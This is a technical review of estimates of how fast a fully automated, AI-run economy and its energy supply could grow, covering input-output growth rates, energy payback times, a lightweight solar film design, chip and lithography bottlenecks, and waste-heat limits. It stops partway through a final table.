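With more than one sector, the growth rate also depends on how much the sectors need from each other. Suppose making $1 of machines a year takes 50 cents of machines as capital and 20 cents of energy a year, and producing $1 of energy a year takes $3 of machines as capital. If nothing wears out and M is the yearly output of machines, the economy needs 0.5M of capital to make machines and 3 × 0.2M = 0.6M to supply the energy for making them. All new machines become capital, so M = g × 1.1M, where g is the growth rate, which gives g = 0.91 a year. If power plants needed twice as much capital, growth would fall to 1/1.7 = 0.59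 a year. How much a sector slows growth therefore depends on the capital it needs per unit of output multiplied by how much of its output the economy uses.

For a whole economy, the calculation has the same form with tables in place of single numbers:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of every sector's output, A the inputs that production uses up, D the capital that wears out, and B the capital each sector needs. A theorem about such tables guarantees one growth rate at which all sectors can expand together, with a single set of proportions between them. *Even If Workers Could Live On Air* (2014), a short account of the theory, describes the zero-wage case as an economy where robots make robots. The highest possible rate of profit then equals the highest possible rate of growth.

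### An estimate for the American economy

Binder applies this method to the US government's 2017 tables of what each industry buys from the others. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses 398 sectors and adds separate data on each sector's buildings and equipment. Binder, who works at the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, published the series himself on an internet forum. He says Anthropic's Claude models helped with every part of it and that he relied heavily on AI for the appendices. His results are best read as careful but rough estimates.

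He assumes that AI can do all human work but that technology otherwise stays the same. A robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers, because it works around the clock. For the thinking, Binder uses a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that about 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a human brain. An eight-chip server, with its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers. If each worker cost $70,000 a year, the server would pay for itself in 17 days. (Binder's text gives about a week, but the difference hardly affects growth.)

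The central case assumes that factories run day and night with normal breaks for maintenance. The economy then grows at 0.79 a year and doubles in ten and a half months. Growth would be 0.56 a year with present working hours and 1.26 if no machine ever stopped. Less detailed tables for other industrial countries give broadly similar rates.

In such an economy, machinery would make up 17% of output, up from 1.1% today, and construction 19.5%, up from 4.7%. Robots would make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%.

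The computing power of AI chips sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year, a continuous rate of 0.92 per year. That is already faster than a fully automated economy could grow in the central case. This pace can continue only while chips keep improving and AI's share of the world's factories and power can still rise.

### Delays, depletion and consumption

The central estimate assumes that a new factory starts work the moment its parts leave the production line. A delay matters because the materials in an unfinished building produce nothing. If capital could grow at rate r without delay, and new capital takes a time L to start working, the actual growth rate g satisfies

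g = r × e^(−gL)

The exponential appears because the capital that starts work today comes from the smaller economy that existed a time L ago. The table shows the result for r = 0.79.

| Delay for all new capital | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 years |
| 3 years | 0.31 | 2.2 years |

Delays matter more as production improves. With a six-month delay, raising r tenfold, to 7.9, would raise growth only fourfold, to 2.4 a year.

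The relevant delay is about half the construction time, because builders use materials gradually. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so the average delay was about three months. In the full model, Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

Miners would have to work poorer deposits as the economy grew. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use. Doubling the world's capital would take about the same amount again. Binder estimates that the ore would then contain about 0.37% copper instead of 0.5%, and that each tonne of copper would need 1.4 times as much mining capital. For metals as a whole, he finds that depletion lowers growth by only about 0.02 a year.

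Oil is a more serious problem. About 1,500 billion barrels remain, and building the present stock of capital took roughly 500 billion. Quadrupling that stock would take roughly another 1,500 billion, which is all the oil left. Natural gas and coal would last longer, but burning them on this scale would severely damage the climate.

Replacing fossil fuels would slow growth because solar and nuclear power need more capital. At projected 2030 costs, Binder finds growth of 0.50 a year if all electricity came from nuclear plants and 0.45 if it came from solar panels with four hours of battery storage. The solar figure is probably too high, as Binder has agreed that four hours of storage is not enough for a reliable supply. The time a solar panel takes to generate as much energy as was used to make it sets a separate upper bound on growth.

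People would also consume part of the output. The United States now consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. Binder expects competition to encourage saving in an automated economy. If one of two equal countries reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would produce twice as much as the second after about two years.

The next table adds these effects one after another.

| Assumption added | Growth per year | Doubling time |
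|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| New capital takes time to start working | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Binder intends the third row to cover the cost of replacing fossil fuels, but its growth rate of 0.70 is well above his own estimates for nuclear or solar power with storage. The rows below it are therefore too optimistic for an economy without fossil fuels. In a later essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) puts the doubling time of such an economy closer to two years than to one, even before allowing for much consumption.

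### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine factories, so growth would start more slowly.

A simple model shows how long the change might take. Suppose investors put a share s of national output into an automated sector that reinvests everything and grows at rate g. Its capital K then changes by

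dK/dt = gK + sY

where Y is the output of the existing economy. If the economy needs capital worth k years of output, the automated sector becomes as large as the existing economy after

t = ln(1 + gk/s)/g

Because s appears inside a logarithm, investing much less delays growth only moderately. Binder finds that the first doubling would take about five years if investors used 13% of national output, roughly the share the United States now spends on buildings and equipment. With 0.1%, it would take about twelve years.

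The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the calculation with 71 sectors and keeps consumption from falling below its present level. Machinery and metal production could double within months, because the economy makes little of either compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity and other utilities would grow most slowly, because the economy already uses a lot of power and each new power plant requires a large amount of capital.

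If factories ran around the clock and new capital worked immediately, energy production would double in 2.4 years. If new capital took six months to start working and half of output were saved, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second would take another 2.3. Even with a one-year delay and a savings rate of 30%, about the present level, the first doubling would take less than seven years. Converting existing buildings and machines to new uses would save a few months at most, because most of them supply goods that people still need and some, such as houses, are of little use in heavy industry.

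For compute, this means that automating all labour would not immediately remove the power constraint.

### Cheaper factories and older recipes

The analysis so far assumes that every factory uses the methods of 2017, but without human workers. Those methods suit an economy with expensive labour and low interest rates. With cheap robots and fast growth, it would often make sense to use more robot labour and less machinery. Binder explores this in the third part of his series and puts the maximum growth rate at 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling in four to eight months.

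He is most confident in the gain from no longer building things that only human workers need, such as offices, canteens and driver's cabs. He estimates that this alone would raise growth to 0.88 a year, even with construction delays. Other gains are less certain. Better management could bring average factories closer to the best ones, and robots could take over work that expensive machines now do.

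Factories could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense when the economy grows slowly, but in an economy that doubles every year, it is a negligible part of the capital stock for most of its life, so the extra durability is hardly worth paying for. Together, these changes raise the estimate to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year.

A second way to make the estimate is to use past production methods. The Von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has fallen by more than half since 1947 because industry replaced workers with machinery, which made workers more productive but increased the capital needed per unit of output. Binder uses a computer to choose the cheapest method from five years between 1947 and 2017 for each of 97 comparable products. The resulting growth rates range from 1.12 a year, when he includes only the most reliable comparisons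 and the savings on human needs, to 1.84 when he includes everything.

These figures are much less certain than the central estimate of Part 1. The limits on how far factories can use cheaper, less durable equipment are Claude's engineering estimates, not based on measurements. The growth rates also assume that AI removes all time spent on permits and cuts most production steps to a third of their current length, which for wafers would mean 30 days instead of 90. No existing plant makes advanced chips that fast in volume.

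### How fast robots could double

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an earlier Forethought paper by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, reached a similar result with much simpler methods. It estimates that the number of robots could initially double in about a year with present physical technology and plenty of AI labour. The most recent doubling in the number of robots took six years.

Davidson and Hadshar start with American manufacturing, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that value were turned into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. They think that AI management and running factories at night would reduce this to a year or less.

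Their other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A human worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Fast growth would require many new factories, and building them in weeks would be very expensive. With these corrections, the doubling time rises to between one and two years. Accounting for cheaper AI labour then lowers it to about one year.

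Neither method is precise. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and its appendix ends with a more cautious guess of a few years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years at times. Growth at that pace is harder for a whole economy, because it cannot draw parts and workers from the rest of industry as a single product can.

The agreement with Binder is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates rest partly on the same idea. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and his former collaborator Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the comparison of capital and output.

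### Whether advanced chips are the bottleneck

One reader of Binder's first article expected advanced chips to hold back everything else, because chip making is so complex and new plants take so long to build that extra spending might not increase production fast enough. He or she thought this might become a problem only after several doublings. Another reader suggested that EUV lithography would be hard to expand but that production of older kinds of chip would not.

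Binder, who comments as djbinder, replied that chips make up too little of the capital in a fast-growing economy to slow it much. If chip plants take longer to build, the economy can build more of them at once. He also said that his estimate describes an economy already arranged for growth, while present shortages reflect today's mix of industries. But he had not studied chips in detail, and he admitted that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector.

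The observed construction times support part of his reply. If every building in the economy took four years to complete, materials would wait about two years on average before the building was finished. In Binder's model, the economy would then grow at 0.48 a year, doubling every 17 months, as long as equipment took only about five weeks to start working. Growth can therefore be fast even if a chip plant takes three or four years to build, provided investors start enough plants early.

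The model is much less convincing on the chips themselves. It uses American tables from 2017, about two years before the industry adopted EUV lithography for volume production. It treats the United States as a closed economy, although the lithography machines come from the Netherlands and most advanced chips from Taiwan. Its capital data cover only about 70 broad industries, so it assumes that a chip plant needs the same capital per dollar of output as electronics manufacturing in general, when an advanced plant almost certainly needs more. The hidden bottleneck that Binder mentions could be in chip manufacturing.

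The cost of computing matters more than Binder suggests in his later essay, where he claims that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would have no significant effect. In the original calculation, if robots cost ten times as much and workers need ten times as much computing, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and the doubling time rises from about ten months to eighteen. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing needed to match the brain covers four orders of magnitude, so the true requirement could be far more than ten times the central figure. Binder agrees that a thousandfold increase could slow growth a great deal, but he expects AI to become more efficient before long.

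People in the chip industry also disagree about how much AI could speed it up. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer who works on chip yields expects AI to do engineering work 100 to 1,000 times faster and planning ten times faster, but doubts that production would speed up much overall. Faster engineers can prevent ruined wafers, but each wafer still has to pass through hundreds of physical steps. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought likewise expects chip production to have the longest delay of the processes by which AI could improve itself.

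For total compute, the growth of EUV lithography capacity is a better indicator than the size of the chip sector. A robot economy might need few chips and double every year, while the supply of AI compute still grew more slowly because lithography machines were scarce. The roughly 50 EUV machines added each year now increase the number in existence by only 15%. Once AI's share of advanced chip production nears its maximum, compute growth will slow unless ASML and its suppliers expand much faster.

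This limit comes from the way the industry now invests. Under the formula for construction delays, ASML's output could double every two or three years. Economic tables cannot show whether its suppliers could train enough workers or automate the work.

### Economists' reasons for expecting slower growth

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to yearly growth. In a widely cited 2024 analysis, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American output by about 1% over a decade. Binder objects that this analysis in effect assumes AI will keep its 2023 abilities. Other analyses allow for much more capable AI and still find moderate growth. In a model by RAND, an American research organisation, the economy is three times as large by 2045 with AI that can fully replace people as with AI that only assists them. The economy Binder describes would reach that size within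 a few years of full automation.

The economists Jones and Tonetti attribute slow growth to weak links, which are tasks that are hard to replace with more of something else. Suppose a product needs ten steps that take equal time. Even if machines do nine of them instantly, workers can make only ten times as many products, because they still have to do the tenth step for each one. In their model, automation speeds up growth slowly, making output 4% higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been and 19% higher in 2060.

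The main disagreement is about how soon machines can do every task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that industry has historically automated about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, half of them would still be left after 34 years. Binder's analysis starts from the point when machines can do them all. A person who reposted Forethought's interview with him objected to this starting point, writing that the analysis shows rapid growth is possible but does little to show how likely it is.

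The chip industry's history also gives some reason for doubt. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* points out that the industry grew faster than the world economy for decades and used its own improved products, yet its growth did not keep accelerating. The comparison is imperfect, since the industry always depended on human workers and on suppliers that grew more slowly. But automating the industry would remove this limit only if its suppliers were automated too.

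The dispute is partly about what to measure. Economists usually forecast the value of all goods and services, while Binder forecasts physical output. If factories become extremely productive, their goods become cheap and a larger share of spending goes to services that people still provide. Measured economic growth can then stay modest while the number of machines rises quickly. Compute depends on machines, so a low forecast for economic growth does not by itself imply a low forecast for compute.

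Weak links in production, by contrast, would limit machines too. Binder answers that workers can move to the tasks AI cannot yet do. If people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, and by then AI may have learned the remaining tasks. This works only if the displaced workers can do those tasks, which is doubtful for the specialised work of building lithography machines. Sales of computing power are also growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate even a 20-fold increase takes little more than three years.

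## The shortest doubling time that matter and energy allow

With the production methods of 2017, a fully automated economy could double about once a year. Binder expects technology to change long before such an economy runs short of minerals, because AI minds would far outnumber human ones within a few doublings.

We can guess how fast production could then become by extrapolating from past industries, where costs fell as output rose. Forethought estimates that the growth rate of the robot population would double with every one to five doublings of the population. If the number of robots rose a billionfold, an initial doubling time of one year would fall to a few days with slow learning, a few hours with typical learning and less than a second with fast learning. No factory will copy itself in less than a second, so the extrapolation must fail at some point, and the energy needed to build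 machines gives a better idea of where.

### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power system is the time it takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ, millions of joules) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days.

Suppose a power system supplies P joules a day, and adding one joule a day of new supply takes T joules. If all the energy goes into expansion, then

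dP/dt = P/T

The supply grows at a rate of 1/T, and T is the payback time in days. Any energy used for something else makes growth slower, so

r ≤ 1/T and doubling time ≥ 0.693 × T

With a payback time of ten days, energy supply takes at least about a week to double. An economy that depends on that supply cannot keep growing faster than that, even if nothing else limits it.

Present solar power allows only slow growth by this measure. In the fourth part of his series, Binder uses 2017 US tables to calculate that solar farm electricity has a payback time of 1.57 years if all industry runs on electricity. That limits the growth rate to 0.64 per year, or one doubling every 13 months. Machine tools could reproduce their own value in about a month.

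A reader of Forethought's post on the industrial explosion argued that solar panels' energy payback times of one to four years set a hard limit on how fast self-copying factories can double. The reader also cited an energy payback time of half a year for a wind turbine in Brazil, and added that smelters and chip factories need energy storage because they cannot shut down whenever the weather changes. The reasoning about payback is correct, but the figures describe equipment designed to be cheap and to last for decades. Another reader replied that no law of physics requires a solar panel to take a year to pay back its energy, since some living plants double within days.

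### The minimum energy of a material

The payback time of a power system is the mass of equipment per watt multiplied by the energy needed to make each kilogram. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy per kilogram.

Iron ore, for example, is mostly iron oxide, and separating the iron from the oxygen takes work. At constant temperature and pressure, the least work any process can use is the change in Gibbs free energy:

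ΔG = ΔH − TΔS

Here ΔH is the change in heat content, T is now the temperature and ΔS is the change in entropy. Splitting one mole of iron oxide (Fe2O3) takes at least 742 kilojoules and yields 0.112 kilograms of iron. The minimum is therefore 0.742 MJ / 0.112 kg = 6.6 MJ per kilogram of iron.

The table compares such minimums with the energy Binder assumes for present production.

| Material | Minimum (MJ/kg) | Present production (MJ/kg) |
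|---|---|---|
| Steel | 6.6 | 13 |
| Aluminium | 29 | 76 |
| Polyethylene | 17.5 | 28 |
| Silicon power devices | 8 | 66 |
| Copper | below 0 | 37 |

The best steel and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum energy, and decades of engineering have hardly changed that ratio. Getting closer to the minimum usually takes more equipment, such as extra stages to recover heat, and building that equipment takes energy too.

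The minimum energy needed to produce copper is negative, because burning the sulphur in its ore releases more energy than freeing the metal requires. In practice, copper still takes a lot of energy, because mines crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

Better chemistry could therefore cut the energy needed to make these materials by a factor of perhaps two to four, but not a hundred. Larger gains have to come from lighter equipment. Another reader of Forethought's post estimated that ordinary machinery takes about 100 MJ per kilogram to make and handles 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. At that rate, it takes four months to three years to handle as much energy as was used to make it. At 400 watts per kilogram, it would take three days.

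### A solar film that lasts one year

Binder's design applies this idea to solar power. He chose solar because fossil fuels are finite and warm the climate, and nuclear plants take a long time to build.

His panel is a plastic film about 85 micrometres thick, which robots would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It contains two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a kind of crystal that needs a thickness of only half a micrometre to absorb nearly all the light it can use. The film weighs 100 grams per square metre, about a hundredth as much as a normal glass panel. Its payback time follows from five numbers:

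1. A sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre, counting nights.
2. The film turns 25% of this into electricity, and dirt, heat and wiring reduce the output by a fifth, which leaves 40 watts.
3. At 40 watts, a square metre produces 3.5 MJ a day.
4. Making a square metre takes 4.1 MJ, about half of it for the plastic.
5. The film therefore pays back its energy in 4.1/3.5 = 1.2 days.

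A complete system also has to supply power at night and carry it to the factories. For storage, Binder uses iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into iron when they charge and let it rust when they discharge. They return only about 55% of the energy, but the ore costs almost nothing. Lithium-ion batteries return 85–90% but need about ten times as much material to store the same amount of energy.

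| Part of the system, with 1,000 km of transmission | Payback time, present processes | Payback time, thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Solar film | 1.8 days | 0.5 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 6.6 days | 2.3 days |
| Storage | 2.0 days | 0.6 days |
| Total | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

The film's share here is more than 1.2 days because the system needs extra film to make up for losses in the batteries and cables. Transmission takes the most energy. Placing the factories next to the panels would cut the payback time from 10.4 days to 4.3, while placing them 3,000 kilometres away would raise it to 28.

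Much of the saving comes from making equipment that lasts one year instead of about 25, since durability is worth little in a fast-growing economy. Even after growth stopped, replacing the whole system every year would take only about 3% of its output.

Scarce elements would become a problem after a few doublings. Binder compares the design's needs with known reserves and estimates that caesium would run out at roughly 60 terawatts and iodine at roughly 70. World energy use is about 18 terawatts. Seawater contains more iodine, and other designs might avoid caesium.

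Binder's table implies that copper would run short once panels covered a little over a quarter of the land, although he thinks this would happen only once they covered most of it. Covering all land would take about 5,300 million tonnes of copper, and known resources are 1,500 million. Aluminium could replace much of the copper. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* reports that motors and transformers wound with aluminium are only about 1.3 times larger for the same output.

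### Adding the factories

The payback time of 10.4 days includes the energy used to make and install the equipment, but not the energy used to build the smelters and factories that make it.

Suppose a factory takes K joules to build, and the goods it makes each day take F joules. Its break-even time is b = K/F days. If production grows at a rate r per day, the economy has to build new factories, which takes rK joules a day for each existing one. This raises the energy needed for each day's goods from F to F + rK, a factor of 1 + rb.

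Binder estimates, for example, that building an aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules. The cell then uses 62 terajoules a year to make 810 tonnes of metal, so after about 16 days it has used as much energy as went into building it. If the number of cells grew by 5% a day, building them would add 16 × 0.05 = 0.8, or 80%, to the energy needed to make aluminium. In today's economy, which grows a few per cent a year, it adds almost nothing.

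Binder makes similar estimates for 36 processes. Each adds its own direct payback time multiplied by its break-even time, and the sum is 154 days squared. The payback time with factories included is therefore 10.4 + 154r days. The growth rate is one divided by this payback time, so

154r² + 10.4r = 1

r = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154))/(2 × 154) = 0.054 per day

The doubling time is 0.693/0.054, or about 13 days. Without the factories it would be 7 days. Delays in making materials and building factories raise it from 13 days to 16.

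| Design | Payback time without factories | Doubling time with factories | With build delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transmission, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| No transmission, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

Storage makes growth faster when power lines are 1,000 kilometres long. A line without storage carries nothing at night and a large current at noon, so it needs about 2.5 times as much metal as a line that carries the same average power steadily.

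Most of the factories in the calculation are lighter than present ones, typically by a factor of one to six. The estimate does not depend heavily on this. When Binder instead uses the amounts of capital in the 2017 tables, the doubling time before delays rises from 13 to 32 days.

If every material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy to produce, the payback time would be 3.4 days. That would allow doubling in 2.4 days, or 3.7 days with production delays. These figures leave out the factories, which would slow growth further.

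### Moving matter and waiting for it

Moving materials takes little energy compared with making them. Binder allows 0.3 MJ to carry a kilogram 1,000 kilometres, about what electric rail uses now. That is 2% of the energy needed to make a kilogram of steel and 0.4% of the energy needed to make a kilogram of aluminium. A very large container ship could carry steel halfway round the world for 0.8 MJ per kilogram.

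The time a part spends in transit adds more to its effective energy requirement than moving it does. As with construction delays, a wait of L days multiplies that requirement by e^(rL), where r is the growth rate. If the economy doubles every 16 days, each day of waiting adds about 4.4%. For a kilogram of steel, that is 0.6 MJ, twice the energy needed to move it 1,000 kilometres. A ship would take about three weeks to go halfway round the world, which would multiply the steel's effective energy requirement by about 2.6.

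Materials typically pass through two or three links between the mine and the finished power system, and each link has its own loading, transport and storage. The table shows roughly how delay at each link affects the design with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission. It assumes 2.5 links and an average wait of ten days for new factories, which reproduces Binder's 16 days when the links add no delay.

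| Delay at each link | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 16 days |
| 1 day | 17 days |
| 3 days | 19 days |
| 10 days | 24 days |
| 30 days | 38 days |
| 90 days | 73 days |

Binder's full calculation likewise gives doubling times between about ten days and a month for all four designs, even with twelve days of delay at each link. He expects AI to cut most delays to under a day. But the table suggests production could still double in about ten weeks even if every link took three months.

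A few very long delays are a more serious problem. A critic of Forethought's post pointed out that a new mine takes more than a decade of exploration and study, then about 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction and starting production. The reply in the comments was that industry could build more mines at once. If robots doubled every year, the number of mines companies could open would grow eightfold every three years.

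That answer works for yearly doublings but not for doublings every 16 days. The economy would then double 59 times while one mine was being built, and nobody could start enough mines in advance. New mines would have to open, or existing ones expand, within weeks. Binder assumes two to five weeks for most of the plants in his design, based on estimates by Claude. At this speed, delays may limit growth more than energy does.

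Carrying power 1,000 kilometres adds about six days to the payback time, while carrying the materials that far adds very little. A fast-growing economy would therefore probably build smelters and data centres next to its solar fields and transport the products.

### Copying at small scale

Living things reproduce much faster than any factory could.

| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions |
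|---|---|
| Fast-growing bacteria | 20 minutes to a few hours |
| Fastest algae and cyanobacteria | about 2 hours |
| Fruit flies | 1–3 days |
| Duckweed | 1.3–4.5 days |
| Rats | about 6 weeks |

A Forethought post uses fruit flies and rats as evidence that complex machines could one day double in days or weeks, since both animals have brains and can act on what they sense. The comparison is loose, however. A reader objected that evolution may not have found the fastest possible replicator. One of the post's authors agreed, and added that fruit flies might be too simple to rebuild an economy, so the true minimum could be shorter or longer.

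Unlike factories, bacteria and animals get the complex molecules they need from their food. One reader estimated that they therefore need only about 1 MJ of energy per kilogram of growth, compared with about 100 MJ for machines that start from rock. Forethought replied that duckweed makes its own food from sunlight and still doubles in days. But duckweed takes its carbon from the air and its minerals from water, so it does not have to crush or melt anything.

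Even algae double in two hours only while they are sparse. If they store 5% of sunlight averaging 200 watts per square metre, they gain 0.86 MJ per square metre a day. Dry plant matter holds about 20 MJ per kilogram, so each square metre can add at most 43 grams a day. A pond with 5 grams of algae per square metre can double within hours, but one with a kilogram per square metre needs more than three weeks.

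#### Nanomachines

Nanomachines are proposed machines with parts the size of molecules. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined one that copied itself in 1,000 seconds while floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals. After ten hours there would be 68 billion of them. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he described a desktop factory that could produce its own weight in about an hour.

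Robert Freitas had earlier worked on a NASA study of a 100-tonne lunar factory that would copy itself in a year. In 2000 he estimated how fast nanomachines could consume the living matter on Earth. Assuming 100 MJ per kilogram processed, he found that they would have to take about 20 months to limit the warming from their waste heat to about 4 °C.

Drexler's example depends on the energy in the bottle of chemicals. At 100 MJ per kilogram, a machine that copied itself in 1,000 seconds would need 100 kilowatts for each kilogram of its mass. Binder's film would have to cover 2,500 square metres to supply that much. Copying this fast is possible only if the chemicals supply the energy, and some other system has to make them.

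Solar-powered nanomachines could double faster than Binder's system if they were thin and used energy where they collected it. If they weighed 100 grams per square metre, took 100 MJ per kilogram to make and turned sunlight into 40 watts per square metre, they would need 2.9 days to collect the energy used to make them and at least two days to double. Binder says energy requirements alone do not rule out doubling times of several days for such a system.

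An economy with ordinary factories and cities would lose most of this advantage, because it would have to store power overnight and send it over long distances. Chemical bonds limit how much energy a kilogram of battery can hold and determine how much energy it takes to make the battery. Even the iron-air design takes 3.8 MJ to build for each megajoule it stores. Transmission lines have to carry the same current whatever machines build them. Binder therefore expects a nanotechnological economy that stores and transmits power to need weeks to double.

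Nobody has built a general-purpose nanomachine that copies itself. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that mechanical fingers made of atoms would be too thick to control a reaction and would stick to the atoms they held. Drexler replied that his designs did not need such fingers and that enzymes already bring molecules together in exact positions. Cells copy themselves at molecular scale in warm water with a narrow set of materials, but it is unknown whether similar machines could make steel or chips. Laboratories that place atoms with a microscope tip still place fewer than one a second.

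Another reader of Forethought's post suggested that AI could design insects that multiply as fast as fruit flies and then merge into large working animals. Starting from one gram and doubling every two days, they could reach the mass of 10 billion 100-kilogram robots in about 100 days. Forethought's author asked whether any known metamorphosis combines separate animals in this way, and pointed out that larger and more complex organisms generally take longer to reproduce. The insects would also have to eat more than a billion tonnes of food, which the calculation leaves out.

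### How far to trust the two-week estimate

The growth rate cannot exceed one divided by the payback time, but the payback time depends on the design. A better design could allow energy supply to double in less than 13 days. Other industries could stop the economy from growing that fast, so the 13-day figure is not a forecast.

The work has not been peer reviewed, and Claude models helped Binder design the system and estimate the mass of its factories. He warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously. But the energy is spread over many materials, so an error in the estimate for one of them would not change the total much. Errors in system-wide assumptions, such as how little plastic a panel needs or how soon a factory can start work, would change it more.

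Several parts of the system are also untested at the necessary scale. The double perovskite cell's record efficiency in the laboratory is 28%. Binder assumes 25% for a whole panel under standard test conditions, which dirt, heat and wiring would reduce to about 20% in the field. The battery's catalyst has worked for hundreds of hours, but the design needs it to last a year, or 8,760 hours. One of Forethought's readers expected fragility to limit how light panels can become, because a panel that cannot survive a windstorm is useless. Replacing half the film every month would take only about 3% of the system's output, but it would also occupy many robots.

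The estimate assumes there are always enough robots and does not calculate how fast industry could make them. It covers power supply and bulk materials such as steel and plastic. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but robots, vehicles and chips might, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced factories. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* raised a related problem with gold and silver, which electronics use. By that reader's quick calculation, extracting them from common rock at the present rate would cost more than the economy produces.

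Chip production time affects even the power system's doubling time, because the system's converters contain silicon switches. Binder's longest production step, refining copper and nickel, takes a week. If the switches took 90 days to make, as advanced wafers do now, the doubling time would rise from 16 days to about 22. The increase is modest because the switches account for only about 1% of the direct energy.

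For AI chips, the delay applies to the whole product. If chip output doubled every 16 days and each wafer took 90 days, plants would have to start about 50 wafers for every one they finished. Cutting the production time to 30 days would lower that number to about four. The plants would also need new lithography machines at the same pace, and nobody has shown that manufacturers could build them in weeks. Energy supply could therefore double much faster than compute.

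## How much energy Earth and the Sun can supply to computers

An energy supply that doubles every year grows a thousandfold in a decade, so the amount of energy available soon matters. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) reports that the world used 1.8 × 10^5 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022. That is an average of about 20 terawatts (TW, or trillions of watts). Electricity accounts for about 3.5 TW of this, and AI computing for perhaps 0.035 TW.

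### Sunlight on the ground

Sunlight is by far the largest flow of energy on Earth. A usable figure takes four steps:

1. The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with an area of 1.27 × 10^14 square metres. At 1,361 watts per square metre, it receives 1.7 × 10^17 watts, or 174,000 TW.
2. Clouds, air and ground reflect about 30% of this, which leaves 122,000 TW.
3. The air absorbs part of the rest, and most of what gets through falls on the sea. Land receives about 185 watts per square metre, counting nights and clouds, or 28,000 TW in all.
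4. Suppose solar panels cover a tenth of the land, in places that receive 200 watts per square metre, and turn a fifth of the light into electricity, as Binder assumes for his plastic film. They would supply about 600 TW.

That is 30 times present energy use, or 4.9 doublings. If AI used all of it, its power use could double about 14 times from today's level. At the leading clusters' pace of one doubling a year, that would take about 14 years.

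Nobody can change how much sunlight reaches the land (the third step), but people can decide how much land to cover with panels (the fourth). A tenth of the land is 15 million square kilometres, about as much as farmers use for crops. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) uses a much lower limit for renewable energy of 200,000 to 1 million terawatt-hours a year, or 23 to 114 TW, taken from an earlier study of suitable sites. At 40 watts per square metre, panels could supply even the higher figure from 1.9% of the land. Scarce materials, such as the caesium and iodine in Binder's film, could run short before panels supplied that much.

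### Waste heat

A computer stores almost none of the energy it uses, so nearly all of it becomes heat within moments. The effect on the climate depends on where the energy came from. Fission, fusion and fossil fuels release energy that was stored in matter, so they add to the heat Earth receives from the Sun. A solar panel uses light that would mostly have warmed the ground, so it mainly moves heat from the solar field to the data centre.

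The Earth must radiate as much energy as it receives, and the radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. A 1% increase in heat therefore raises the temperature by about a quarter of 1%. For a small amount of added heat,

warming = (T/4) × (added heat / absorbed sunlight)

where T is the average surface temperature, 288 K, and the absorbed sunlight averages 238 watts per square metre. Suppose fusion plants supply 1,000 TW. Spread over the Earth's 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, this is 1.96 watts per square metre, and the warming is 72 × 1.96/238 = 0.59 °C.

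To estimate warming, Hein and Rudelle divide the added power by the power of the sunlight reaching Earth and multiply the result by 114 °C. For 1,000 TW, this gives 0.66 °C. They describe the 114 °C constant as low and also try values up to 154 °C, the highest of which would give 0.89 °C.

Both methods leave out feedbacks such as melting ice, which exposes darker ground, so Balbi and Lingam expect their formula to underestimate warming. In a comparison for the continental United States and western Europe, the formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, while a climate simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. Climate scientists' usual central estimate is 3 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, or nearly 0.8 °C for each extra watt per square metre once all feedbacks have acted.

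| Added power | Watts per m² | Energy balance | Hein and Rudelle | With feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
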